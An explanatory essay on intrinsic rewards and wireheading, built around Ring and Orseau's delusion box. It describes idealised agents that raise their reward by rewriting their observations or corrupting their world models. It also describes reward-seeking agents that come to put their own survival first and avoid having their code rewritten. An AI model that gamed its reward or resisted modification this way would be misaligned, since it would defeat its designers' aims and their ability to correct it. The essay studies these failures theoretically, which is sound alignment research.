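# Would an Agent Rewarded for Curiosity or Control Deceive Itself? Delusion Boxes and Model Corruption

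## Intrinsic rewards and two ways to inflate them

An intrinsic reward is one that an artificial agent computes from its own experience or model of the world. An extrinsic reward comes from outside the agent for completing a task, such as a point for each parcel delivered. Researchers use intrinsic rewards when nobody has specified a task yet, or when task rewards are too rare to learn from. They took the idea from psychology, where intrinsic motivation means doing something for its own sake, out of curiosity or for the sense of being in control.

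A robot rewarded for control over what its camera will show can increase its reward by learning to open doors, since every room it can enter adds views it can bring about. It can also wire its own buttons to the camera feed, so that each combination of buttons produces a different test picture. Both plans may raise the computed reward, but only the first gives the robot more control over the building. Which plan earns more reward depends on exactly how the designers define "control" and where the robot gets the figures used to calculate it.

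### The agent and its incentives

The usual formal setting is an idealised one. In the version that Ring and Orseau use in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), an agent and its environment take turns: the agent outputs an action a, the environment returns an observation o, and so on. The sequence of all actions and observations so far is the history h. The agent does not know which environment it is in. It starts with a prior ρ, which gives a probability to each possible environment (each one a computer program that turns actions into observations), and it discards every environment whose output would have differed from the history. A utility function u(h) scores histories. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected future utility, where the value of action a after history h is

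V(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) × [ w · u(hao) + max over a′ of V(hao, a′) ]

To work this out, the agent considers each observation that might follow a. It adds the utility of the longer history hao to the value of the best next action a′, then weights the sum by the probability of that observation. The factor w sets how much utility counts at each future step, and so how far ahead the agent looks. No computer could run this agent in general. Ring and Orseau use it because only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, which makes them useful for studying what an objective favours in the limit.

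Such an agent has an incentive to rewire its camera when some plan that includes the rewiring has a higher value than every plan that doesn't. The agent doesn't need to enjoy anything or have a hidden motive. Suppose the robot can currently produce 4 distinguishable camera views, opening a door would raise that to 8, and five rewired on/off buttons would let it put any of 32 pictures on the feed. On the measure of control defined below, these options score 2, 3 and 5 bits. If both plans are certain to work and take the same effort, rewiring has the higher value. If rewiring has an even chance of ruining the camera, which would leave 0 bits, its expected score falls to 2.5 bits, below the door's 3.

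So we cannot infer an agent's incentives from its goal alone. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe incentives as secondary objectives that the goal and the environment induce together. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give exact definitions for agents that make a single decision. One of their examples is a system that picks posts for a user and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. To test whether the system has an incentive to act through those opinions, we ask how many clicks a default post would get if a different post had already shaped them. If that number differs from what the default post would otherwise get, the system can influence its utility through the user's opinions. The same test applies to the robot,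 with the camera feed in place of the opinions. The test concerns only optimal plans, and whether a given trained system ever finds such a plan is an empirical question.

### Surprise, information gain and empowerment

The common intrinsic rewards all come out of information theory, and a coin is enough to explain the two ideas they share. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome X is before anyone sees it:

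H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with heads on both sides has none. Mutual information measures how much of that uncertainty goes away when one learns something else, Y:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If someone tosses a fair coin behind a screen and always calls out the result correctly, each call gives 1 bit of information about the coin. A caller who guesses gives 0 bits, and one who is right nine times in ten gives 0.53.

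**Surprise** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed:

surprise = −log₂ ρ(o | h, a)

If a forecaster puts the chance of snow at 1 in 1,024 and it snows, the surprise is 10 bits. Entropy is the average surprise, as Salge, Glackin and Polani note in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014). An entropy-seeking agent values observations to which its model assigns low probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this agent's value as the expectation of −log ξ, where ξ is the agent's overall probability for what it observes. Two related rewards are common in practice. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) rewards novelty, the negative logarithm of the share of its time the agent has spent in a state, so a room that accounts for 1 visit in 32 scores 5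 bits. Other designs reward prediction error, the distance between the next state and the model's forecast of it, an idea that *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 work.

**Information gain** is the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs about which hypothesis is true:

information gain = H(beliefs before) − H(beliefs after)

An information-seeking agent maximises the information it expects to gain from what it observes. For example, someone who picks at random between an ordinary coin and a two-headed one starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin they have. A toss comes up tails with probability 1/4, which shows that the coin is ordinary and gains the whole bit. It comes up heads with probability 3/4, which only shifts the odds to two to one for the two-headed coin and gains about 0.08 bits. The expected gain is therefore about 0.31 bits. A single observation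 can leave an agent less certain if it contradicts a confident belief, but the gain averaged over what the agent expects to see is never negative. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) notes that this expected gain is the mutual information between future inputs and whatever the agent is trying to find out.

Surprise and information gain differ when observations are random. Once the agent knows the coin is ordinary, every further toss still brings 1 bit of surprise but no information gain. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents in small grid worlds, shows how this difference affects behaviour. When a source of random observations is next to the starting square, the entropy-seeking agents stay and watch it, while the information-seeking agent goes off to explore.

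**Empowerment** is the measure behind the robot's "control". Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005), define it as the channel capacity from a sequence of n actions, A, to the sensor reading S that follows them:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Channel capacity is the most information that can be sent reliably from an input to an output. Here the input is the agent's actuators and the output is its own sensors. If an agent on an endless grid can step up, down, left or right, and its sensors report its position, its four actions have four distinct results, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent that can set any of N distinguishable states has log₂ N bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions do nothing has zero. Mantiuk and colleagues describe a child with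 two toys, one that lights up when the child presses a button and one that flickers at random. The first toy gives the child 1 bit of empowerment if the choice is to press or not to press, and the second gives none because the child's actions don't affect the flicker.

Empowerment measures what an agent could do. The calculation maximises over all ways of choosing actions, regardless of what the agent then does, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states explicitly that this maximisation serves to score a state, not to predict behaviour. The robot with 32 pictures available has an empowerment of 5 bits even if it never presses a button.

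The choice of S also matters. Klyubin and colleagues tie the measure to what the agent perceives, so influence that only an onlooker could detect doesn't count. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot may be able to push a box, but if its sensors cannot register where the box is, the pushing adds nothing to its empowerment. Other versions, including the one in *Goal Revelation*, measure the capacity from the agent's actions to later states of the world. The rewired camera scores 5 bits under the first kind of definition. Under the second, its score depends on whether the picture on the robot's own camera feed counts as part of the state of the world.

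### Changing the observations, changing the model

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) divides most schemes for choosing actions into three steps. The agent updates its knowledge of what its actions do, evaluates those consequences against an internal objective, and selects an action based on that evaluation. An intrinsic reward is part of the second step and takes its inputs from the first, so a falsely high score can arise in two places.

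One way to inflate an intrinsic reward is to tamper with observations before they reach the model, changing how they relate to the world so that the rewarded quantity rises. The rewired camera is an example. The general form is the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau argue that several kinds of agent would do so. But not every change to a sensor is cheating. Klyubin and colleagues list two ways for an agent to raise its empowerment: moving to places where its actions have more reliable effects, and modifying its sensors and actuators. They treat the second as ordinary adaptation, and a better eye does let an animal see more of what it does. They also note that an animal that can make a flash visible to its own eyes gains empowerment from it, whether or not the flash is useful.

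An agent can also inflate its reward through model corruption, which means making its world model, memory or learning rule less accurate because this raises the rewarded quantity. The robot, for example, computes its empowerment from a table of probabilities, p(s | a), for what its camera will show after each combination of buttons. If it overwrites the table so that 32 combinations lead to 32 different pictures, the formula returns 5 bits, even with no door open and no wire in place. An agent rewarded for information gain could erase what it has learned about the coin from the drawer and earn the gain again. An agent rewarded for prediction error could switch off its learning rule and keep making errors about things it might have learned to predict.

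An extrinsic reward gives much less reason for this. A delivery robot that spoils its own map will deliver fewer parcels, and someone else counts them. The map affects the reward only through what the robot does with it. With an intrinsic reward, a bad model still leads to worse actions, but the model is also used to calculate the reward. *World Discovery Models* (2019), following Schmidhuber, lists a reward generator built on the world model among the components of a curious agent. Mantiuk and colleagues compute all their intrinsic rewards from the agent's internal representation of its situation, never from the true state. Salge and colleagues require that an intrinsic motivation be something an agent can evaluate from its own sensor values and world models, without outside feedback on its performance. This requirement is sensible if the agent is to work alone in an unfamiliar place, but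 it also means that nothing outside the agent checks the reward.

The dependence appears even when nothing corrupts the model. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that has barely explored some region, so its model treats the outcomes there as noise. The agent computes a low empowerment for the region and avoids it, although more exploration might have shown that its actions work well there. This error comes from too little exploration, and it lowers the score. An error counts as model corruption only when the agent makes or keeps it because it raises the score. Accuracy can also raise the score. The creature on the endless grid has 2 bits of empowerment if it knows its position and none if it has no idea where it is.

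The formal agent above cannot corrupt its model, because its prior ρ is fixed, its history only grows, and its actions cannot change its update rule. An agent can corrupt its model only if its actions can alter the model directly, as they could if the model were stored in files on a robot's disk, or if its behaviour influences the data the model learns from. The second condition holds for nearly every agent that gathers its own training data.

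Such shortcuts belong to a wider family called wireheading, which means raising the measured reward by acting on the measurement instead of on what the designers meant it to measure. The idea goes back to Olds and Milner (1954), whose *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* reported that current delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain works as a reward. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), James Olds discovered the effect when a rat receiving quarter-second bursts of current through an electrode in its brain kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had received the last one. In later tests in a Skinner chamber, the rat could work a bar to send the current to its own brain. The novelist Larry Niven coined the word "wirehead" in 1969 for people who do the same.

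Hibbard (2013) observes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that the analogy between a wireheading rat and an agent with a delusion box is exact if the agent receives a reward signal. The agent uses the box to raise its observed reward, just as the rat pushes a bar to receive current. Other agents have no reward signal to manipulate, but Hibbard thinks the delusion box is still the natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to them. To avoid the problem, he proposes defining utility over a learned model of the world.

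## The delusion box and four kinds of agent

Ring and Orseau add the delusion box to their formal setting by splitting the environment in two. The inner environment is the world in the ordinary sense. The box sits between that world and the agent's sensors, and every action has one component for each:

a = ⟨d, aᵉ⟩

The component aᵉ is an ordinary action, such as a movement, and it goes to the inner environment. The component d is a program, which the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends back. If the inner environment outputs oᵉ, the agent receives

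o = d(oᵉ)

Suppose a thermometer in a cold room outputs 12. If d is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the agent reads 12. If d always outputs 21, the agent reads 21 whatever the temperature. The box starts with the identity function, so an agent that never changes d gets unaltered observations. The inner environment cannot read d. Ring and Orseau assume this for simplicity and to emphasise how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings, but it also means that no supervisor in the inner environment can inspect d and react to it.

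The agent doesn't know at first that its actions have two components. It only knows that different actions lead to different observations, and a world with a delusion box is one hypothesis among many. P(DB) is the total probability it gives to environments that contain a box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P(DB) to be as high as each argument requires. This is a strong assumption, because an agent that stopped exploring early might never find evidence of the box.

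The four agents are versions of the formal agent described above and differ only in their utility function u and their weighting w of future steps. Ring and Orseau model that formal agent on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal but incomputable reinforcement learner. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued before 2011 that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau also studied agents that receive no reward signal.

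### Three agents that use the box

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward r between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and its utility is the latest reward, u(h) = r. It gives equal weight to every step up to a fixed distance m ahead and ignores later steps. Statement 1 is that this agent will use the box.

The argument compares the best plan that uses the box with the best plan that doesn't. If the box exists, the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1. Even if the plan earned nothing in worlds without a box, it would therefore be worth at least P(DB) per step. An honest plan earns some average reward r̄ if the box exists. If there is no box, it earns at most 1. So the honest plan is worth at most P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)), and the box is certain to be the better choice when

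P(DB) > P(DB) × r̄ + 1 − P(DB), which rearranges to P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. At P(DB) = 0.7, using the box is worth at least 0.7 and acting honestly is worth at most 0.65. The threshold rises with the average honest reward, from 0.5 when that reward is 0 to 0.91 when it is 0.9. An agent that already receives a reward of 1 at every step has no reason to use the box.

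The agent switches no later than this threshold, because the argument uses the assumptions most favorable to honesty. Suppose instead that the agent would earn 0.5 honestly with or without a box, and that trying to use a box that isn't there earns 0. Then it switches as soon as P(DB) passes 0.5. If a failed attempt doesn't reduce the agent's reward, any probability above zero is enough.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument and points out that it holds for any method of assigning probabilities to histories, not just AIXI's prior.

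The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 at the step when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other step. It can reach the goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value, so a goal k steps ahead is worth 2⁻ᵏ. The agent is vulnerable to the delusion box because it tests for the goal using only its observations, so a goal like "the parcel is on the doorstep" has to be written as something like "the camera shows a parcel on a doorstep".

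Let n be the length of the shortest sequence of observations that passes the test, and let l be the number of steps the honest route takes, where l ≥ n. Programming the box to output the passing sequence is worth at least P(DB) × 2⁻ⁿ, and the honest route is worth at most 2⁻ˡ. The box is therefore the better choice when P(DB) > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ. If three observations would pass the test and the honest route takes eight steps, the threshold is 1/32, or about 0.03. If the honest route takes four steps, the threshold is 1/2. An agent with a distant goal will thus try the box on little evidence, while a reward seeker that receives high rewards needs to be nearly sure (Statement 2).

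The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and it weights future steps as the reward seeker does. It always predicts the observation that is most probable under its prior ρ, updated on the history. Suppose each observation is either 0 or 1. When the agent is wrong, it gave the true observation a probability of at most one half, so each mistake rules out environments that hold at least half of the remaining prior weight. The remaining weight can't fall below that of the true environment, so if the true environment started with a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰, the agent makes at most about 40 mistakes.

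But the agent can predict well once it establishes that a box exists, even if it hasn't identified the true environment. If environments with boxes together hold 1/8 of the prior weight, the agent needs only about three mistakes to settle on that group. Once the group holds more than half of the remaining weight, the agent can program the box to output 0 for ever and always predict 0. This spares it up to 37 further mistakes. It also stops learning, because every environment with a box would now produce the same zeros. Ring and Orseau conclude in Statement 3 that the predictor will use the box, although here they only compare numbers of mistakes and don't derive a full inequality between the values of two plans.

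Ring and Orseau liken the reward seeker to a human drug user, except that the agent can still reason about the world. It can replace the reward and leave the rest of each observation alone, so it still receives information about its surroundings. The goal seeker and the predictor have to replace the observations themselves and so lose that information, which Ring and Orseau consider closer to human drug use.

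### Why the knowledge seeker looks outside

The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here ρ(h) is the total prior weight of all the environments that would have produced the history h. Ruling out an environment lowers ρ(h) and so raises the agent's utility. Only the utility exactly m steps ahead counts, so the agent plans to know as much as possible at that step and has no preference for learning sooner. Because improbable observations rule out the most environments, it chooses actions that maximise the entropy of its inputs, and is therefore closely related to the entropy-seeking agent.

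With the same figures, the knowledge seeker gains little from the box. If it programs the box to output zeros, every environment with a box remains consistent with the history, so ρ(h) cannot fall below 1/8 and the agent's utility cannot rise above −0.125. If it watches the inner environment instead, each observation can eliminate environments that would have behaved differently. ρ(h) can then fall towards 2⁻⁴⁰, the weight of the true environment alone, and the utility rises almost to 0. The constant feed contains no new information, which is why the predictor prefers it and the knowledge seeker avoids it.

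A cleverer program would not change this. Even if the box output the random-looking digits of π, the agent would know each digit in advance, because it wrote the program and has unlimited computing power. Every environment with a box would also produce the same digits. The only exception to the argument is a box with access to real noise, and that exception is serious for agents that value improbable observations.

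Statement 4 is more cautious than this argument may suggest. Under it, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box", but could still use it occasionally. The agent might run a program for a few steps to find out whether the box exists, or use one that swaps every 0 and 1, which loses no information and so doesn't harm the agent's knowledge.

The word "optimal" is a bigger restriction, because an optimal agent uses the true environment to predict the results of its actions, though it still scores histories with the ignorant prior ρ. It is like a teacher who knows how every experiment will turn out and picks the ones that would teach a pupil most. A learning agent has to guess which experiments will be informative, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect it to behave similarly.

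A theorem makes this expectation more credible. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proves that a learning knowledge seeker is strongly asymptotically optimal for a certain class of horizon functions. This means that in the long run its choices become as good, by its own measure, as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) states that the result covers all deterministic computable environments. A deterministic world with a delusion box should be one of these environments, so an agent covered by the theorem should eventually treat the box as the optimal agent does, though the theorem doesn't limit how long this may take.

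Ring and Orseau call the other results "statements" backed by "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. Hibbard says the arguments about the reward seeker, the goal seeker and the predictor look formal but are not complete proofs.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far we have assumed that nothing in the world can damage the agents, so they have had nothing to lose by using the box. AIXI is defined with the same assumption. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but certainly doesn't think that the game is simulating him. The assumption fails for real machines, because they run on hardware that the world can damage.

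Ring and Orseau approached this problem in two steps. In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let the environment read the agent's code but not change it. They asked whether various agents would accept what they call the Simpleton Gambit, a choice to modify themselves to their own detriment. In the paper on the delusion box, the environment can also write the code. An action now has three components:

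a = ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩

The new component c′ is the code that the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns the code c that will actually run, which may differ from c′. The code is stored in the inner environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside that environment executes it, so the agent is only partly inside its world.

Planning also changes, because the agent can no longer assume that it will choose the best action at every later step. Instead, it predicts what the code in place at each step would do and scores the result with its present utility function. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016), the ability to self-modify is harmless only when an agent does both. Such an agent has no reason to swap its goal for an easier one.

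But careful self-modification does not protect against the delusion box. The reward seeker can benefit from the box without changing its utility function, because that function already values a forged reward as highly as a real one. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite will serve its utility function. Ring and Orseau note that even this program would use the box.

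#### Survival and the reward seeker

Ring and Orseau call an agent mortal if the environment can overwrite its code, since a rewritten agent may no longer pursue its old utility. They introduce a survival agent, whose utility is 1 if its current code is its original code c₀ and 0 otherwise. This agent cannot use the delusion box to fake its own survival, because the box changes only the ordinary part of the observation and the code arrives separately. Ring and Orseau think it intuitively clear that the agent would avoid the box, which provides no information about threats to its code. The exception is a world that rewrites any agent that does not use the box.

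The survival agent has its own weakness, which is that it stops exploring in some environments (Statement 5). For example, an environment might delete the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restore it on the next step. Once the agent considers this hypothesis probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it will never find out if the deletions stop.

In Statement 6, Ring and Orseau claim that the optimal reinforcement-learning agent is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. They argue for this in a special case with two conditions. First, only two programs can ever run: the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action, proposes itself as its successor and sets the box to output 0. Second, the agent can forge its reward without losing information, because the rest of the observation has room for everything the inner environment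 sends, including the true reward.

While the original code runs, an optimal agent programs the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton takes over, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is intact, just like the survival agent's utility. Both agents look equally far ahead, so the same plans are best for both.

An agent with a horizon of 1,000 steps expects to lose 10 units of reward if it takes a 1% risk of an immediate rewrite. Its reward is already at the maximum, so nothing in the inner environment can make up for that loss. The agent therefore puts survival first, and its original task affects its choices only when doing the task happens to keep it safe.

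Ring and Orseau believe that the special case has a more general meaning, and that real reward seekers with access to a delusion box could behave precisely like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". But the equivalence holds only for a particular reward scale. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define an agent's death as the end of all its observations and actions. They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. If no reward is ever negative, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as it has an alternative worth more than 0. If every reward is negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

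Ring and Orseau's rewards run from 0 to 1, so the simpleton's 0 is the worst possible outcome. If rewards ran from −1 to −0.1 and death still gave 0, the best forged reward would be −0.1 a step, and the agent would do better to die. A delusion box produces a drive to survive only if the forged reward is higher than the reward after death.

Statement 6 also concerns only the agent that knows its environment. Ring and Orseau find it reasonable to assume that the learning agent will eventually behave the same way. Martin and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. They prove that AIXI grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives, whatever the true risk. It can still assign a high probability of death to actions it doesn't take. A learning reward seeker might therefore be careless about the dangers of its usual actions and needlessly afraid of other actions.

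#### Blindness and the other agents

The goal seeker has a harder problem than the reward seeker, because to satisfy its goal through the box it must replace its observations, which it may need to stay alive. Ring and Orseau expect that, depending on the goal, the agent will either find a safe place in the inner environment and only then use the box, or pursue the goal honestly and leave the box alone. The box becomes more attractive if pursuing the goal honestly is dangerous. Ring and Orseau suggest that the agent could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating with its environment, so it could act on the world a good deal before deceiving itself.

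The predictor faces the sharpest conflict. In Ring and Orseau's special case for this agent, the simpleton makes the box pass on the inner environment's output unchanged. If the predictor's code turned into the simpleton, the agent would face a complex world that it predicts badly, and its utility would stay low for a long time. While its own code runs, it can use the box to make perfect predictions indefinitely. So the optimal predictor, which already knows what the environment will do, behaves much like a survival agent.

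The learning predictor doesn't know what is coming, so to detect a threat it has to let real observations through, and it may fail to predict each one. Suppose it looks outside the box at one step in ten and mispredicts every time. It then earns 90% of the maximum reward for as long as it survives, so looking increases its total reward only if it extends its expected life by more than a ninth. If threats are rare, or the agent could do little about them, it does better never to look. Ring and Orseau call this a cruel dilemma and suspect that the predictor would find the box "quite appealing".

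The knowledge seeker also needs to protect its code, since a simpleton would choose uninformative actions. Ring and Orseau say that the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". Yet in Statement 7 they argue that it doesn't reduce to a survival agent, using the simpler case of a surprise-seeking agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever its observation differs from its prediction. For this agent to be equivalent to the survival agent, its utility would have to be 1 exactly when its code is intact. If a modified agent receives only a predictable 0, intact code is necessary for surprise, but it isn't sufficient. An agent that hides in a sealed room keeps its code but soon knows the room too well to be surprised. The reward seeker can use the box to get maximum reward just by existing, but the surprise seeker can't use it this way as long as it can predict the box's output.

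The organisers of AGI-11, the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence, gave the two papers their $1,000 theory prize. On the conference's *Prizes* page, they describe the papers as important steps in connecting abstract theory with building AGI systems and embedding them in the world.

Ring and Orseau conclude that, of the four designs, the knowledge seeker may be the most suitable basis for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with general rather than specialised abilities, because it alone keeps interacting with the inner environment and so behaves as its designers intended. This claim is about self-deception, and an agent that doesn't deceive itself could still run experiments that nobody else would welcome. Hibbard objects on more practical grounds that the knowledge seeker avoids the box because of a very specialised utility function, while people will want agents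 for many other purposes. He hopes that defining utility over a learned model will give protection that doesn't depend on curiosity.

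## Surprise, novelty and knowledge gain

The knowledge seeker loses its reason to avoid the delusion box if the box contains a source of real noise. Hibbard (2015) adds in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the argument for avoiding the box also depends on the agent being unable to predict the environment.

In the earlier example, environments with a box held 1/8 of the prior weight and the true environment held 2⁻⁴⁰, so honest learning could never bring ρ(h) below 2⁻⁴⁰. Suppose now that the box can show one of four symbols at random, each with probability 1/4. Each step then divides the weight of the environments with such a box by four, so after 19 steps they contribute 1/8 × 4⁻¹⁹, or 2⁻⁴¹, to ρ(h). Counting only those environments, the agent has learned nothing about the inner environment, but its utility −ρ(h) is already higher than if it had learned everything about it.

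Seeking improbable observations is therefore a good way to gain knowledge only in a world without randomness.

### Improbable observations and changed beliefs

An agent that considers many possible environments ν gives each one a weight w(ν). Its probability for the next observation e is the weighted average of their predictions:

ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e)

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that this probability can lie between 0 and 1 for two reasons. The agent may be uncertain which environment it is in, which spreads the weights w(ν) over several hypotheses. Or the environments may themselves be noisy, which puts ν(e) between 0 and 1. They compare three agents that differ only in their utility functions:

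- Square: u(e) = −ξ(e)
- Shannon: u(e) = −log₂ ξ(e)
- Kullback-Leibler (KL): u(e) = H(w before e) − H(w after e)

The Square and Shannon agents are entropy-seeking. The Square agent's utility is Ring and Orseau's −ρ(h) applied to one observation at a time. The two agents differ mainly in how they value very rare events. If an observation's probability drops from one in a thousand to one in a million, the Shannon agent's utility doubles from about 10 bits to about 20, while the Square agent's rises only from −0.001 to −0.000001.

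The KL agent is information-seeking. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, designed it for worlds that contain randomness. Its name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The information it expects to gain is the average divergence between each hypothesis and the agent's overall forecast:

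expected information gain = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

If every hypothesis gives the same probabilities for the static on a screen, each divergence is zero, and the agent expects to gain nothing however unpredictable the static is. An equivalent way to write the sum makes the comparison with surprise clearer:

expected information gain = H(ξ) − Σ w(ν) · H(ν)

H(ξ) is the surprise the agent expects. The sum that follows it is the surprise the agent would still expect if it knew which environment it was in. In a deterministic world this sum is zero, so the Shannon agent and the KL agent expect the same reward from the next observation. In a noisy world the Shannon agent is also rewarded for the remaining surprise, and that reward never runs out.

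This is why the optimality theorem for entropy seekers covers only deterministic environments. *AIXIjs* cites a theorem by Orseau that extends asymptotic optimality to general environments for the KL agent. Orseau and colleagues also show that the KL agent doesn't count noise as information, learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. A delusion box that the agent could never switch off would presumably be such a trap, since no further information about the world could reach the agent.

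In *AIXIjs*, Aslanides's "Hooked on noise" demonstration places a noise source beside the starting square of a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. The source emits random observations from an alphabet so large that each one is less probable than anything the agent expects to meet by exploring. Both entropy seekers therefore stay at the source, while the KL agent explores. Aslanides built this grid specifically to trap the entropy seekers, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show how common such traps are.

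A second grid has a dispenser that gives a reward at random on 75% of the steps an agent spends there, but no deliberate trap. In one version, the agents knew the layout of the maze and were unsure only where the dispenser was. After 200 steps, the KL agent had visited 77% of the reachable squares on average and the two entropy seekers about 66%. The entropy seekers stayed at the dispenser once they found it, because its rewards were the only thing they still could not predict. The KL agent had nothing more to learn after finding the dispenser, so it valued every action at zero and wandered at random.

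In another version, the agents treated the contents of each square as a separate question. The KL agent then visited 99% of the squares, the Square agent 87% and the Shannon agent 73%. Aslanides attributes the Shannon agent's low score to its unlimited utility, which made the approximate planner pursue less and less probable events. The KL agent improved from 77% to 99% because an information seeker explores only what its hypotheses leave uncertain, and this version gave it more to be uncertain about.

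The entropy seekers also collected more of the dispenser's reward than an agent designed to maximise reward. The dispenser was the only source of both noise and reward, but Aslanides had no good explanation for the size of the gap. A high task score doesn't prove that a curious agent is learning anything.

### What a rewritten observation can add

Suppose an agent has two equally likely hypotheses about the inner environment. One predicts that a signal light will be on with probability 0.9, and the other with probability 0.1. The agent therefore expects the light to be on with probability 0.5, so looking at it brings 1 bit of surprise. Whether the light is on or off, the odds shift to nine to one in favor of one hypothesis, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The agent started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so an honest look gains 0.53 bits of knowledge.

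The agent could also pass the light through a delusion box. Here are the results for a few programs:

| What the agent sees | Expected surprise | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The light, unaltered | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| The light, always inverted | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| The light, inverted at random one time in five | 1 bit | 0.17 bits |
| A constant picture | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| One of four symbols, chosen at random | 2 bits | 0 bits |

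The Shannon and Square agents do best with the random symbols, which raise the Square agent's expected utility from −0.5 to −0.25. The KL agent does best with the light. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* describes information gain as steering an agent towards inputs that are diverse but predictable. The constant picture isn't diverse, and nobody can predict the random symbols.

No program could give the KL agent more than 0.53 bits about the inner environment from this one look. The reason is a theorem called the data-processing inequality: processing a message cannot add information about its source. To apply it, let θ stand for the facts about the inner environment that the agent wants to learn, oᵉ for the honest observation and o for what the box delivers. The expected information gain is then I(θ; o), the form in which Biehl and colleagues write the information seeker's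 objective. We can split the information that o and oᵉ jointly carry about θ in two ways:

I(θ; oᵉ) + I(θ; o | oᵉ) = I(θ; o) + I(θ; oᵉ | o)

The second term on the left is the extra information that o gives to someone who has already seen oᵉ. It is zero, because once oᵉ is known, the only other influences on o are the box's program and perhaps some random numbers, and neither depends on θ. Therefore

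I(θ; o) = I(θ; oᵉ) − I(θ; oᵉ | o) ≤ I(θ; oᵉ)

The subtracted term is the information the rewriting destroys. It is 0 bits if the box always inverts the light, 0.36 bits if the box inverts it at random one time in five, and the full 0.53 bits if the box shows a constant picture.

The result for a single observation also holds for plans of many steps, where what the agent sees affects what it does next. For any plan that uses the box, the agent could instead leave its observations unaltered, compute what the box would have shown (drawing its own random numbers if the box is noisy), and act on that as the plan says. It would take the same ordinary actions and know at least as much about the inner environment. This relies on Ring and Orseau's assumption that the inner environment cannot detect the box's program. If a door opened only for agents using the box, an agent that left its observations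 unaltered could miss what was behind it.

The inequality shows that the box can't increase the information the agent expects to gain, but the box doesn't always reduce it. A program that displays the light together with a random symbol yields 3 bits of surprise but the same 0.53 bits of information as the light alone, so the information seeker has no reason to prefer or avoid it. The agent also becomes more indifferent as it learns. If the light is on at the first look, the agent can expect only 0.21 bits from a second, and it can never expect more from all its looks together than the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with. Once nothing about the inner environment is uncertain, even the constant picture is as good as anything else. The KL agent had reached this point when it wandered at random in the dispenser grid, so it would have had no reason to avoid a delusion box there.

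The inequality also has an exception, because it covers only information about the inner environment. If the agent is uncertain about the box as well, the box's output is informative. An agent that gives even odds that a box exists can gain up to 1 bit by running a short test program. Hibbard mentions in passing that people who avoid deluding themselves may still experiment with a delusion box to learn how it works. Ring and Orseau's Statement 4 also allows this behaviour.

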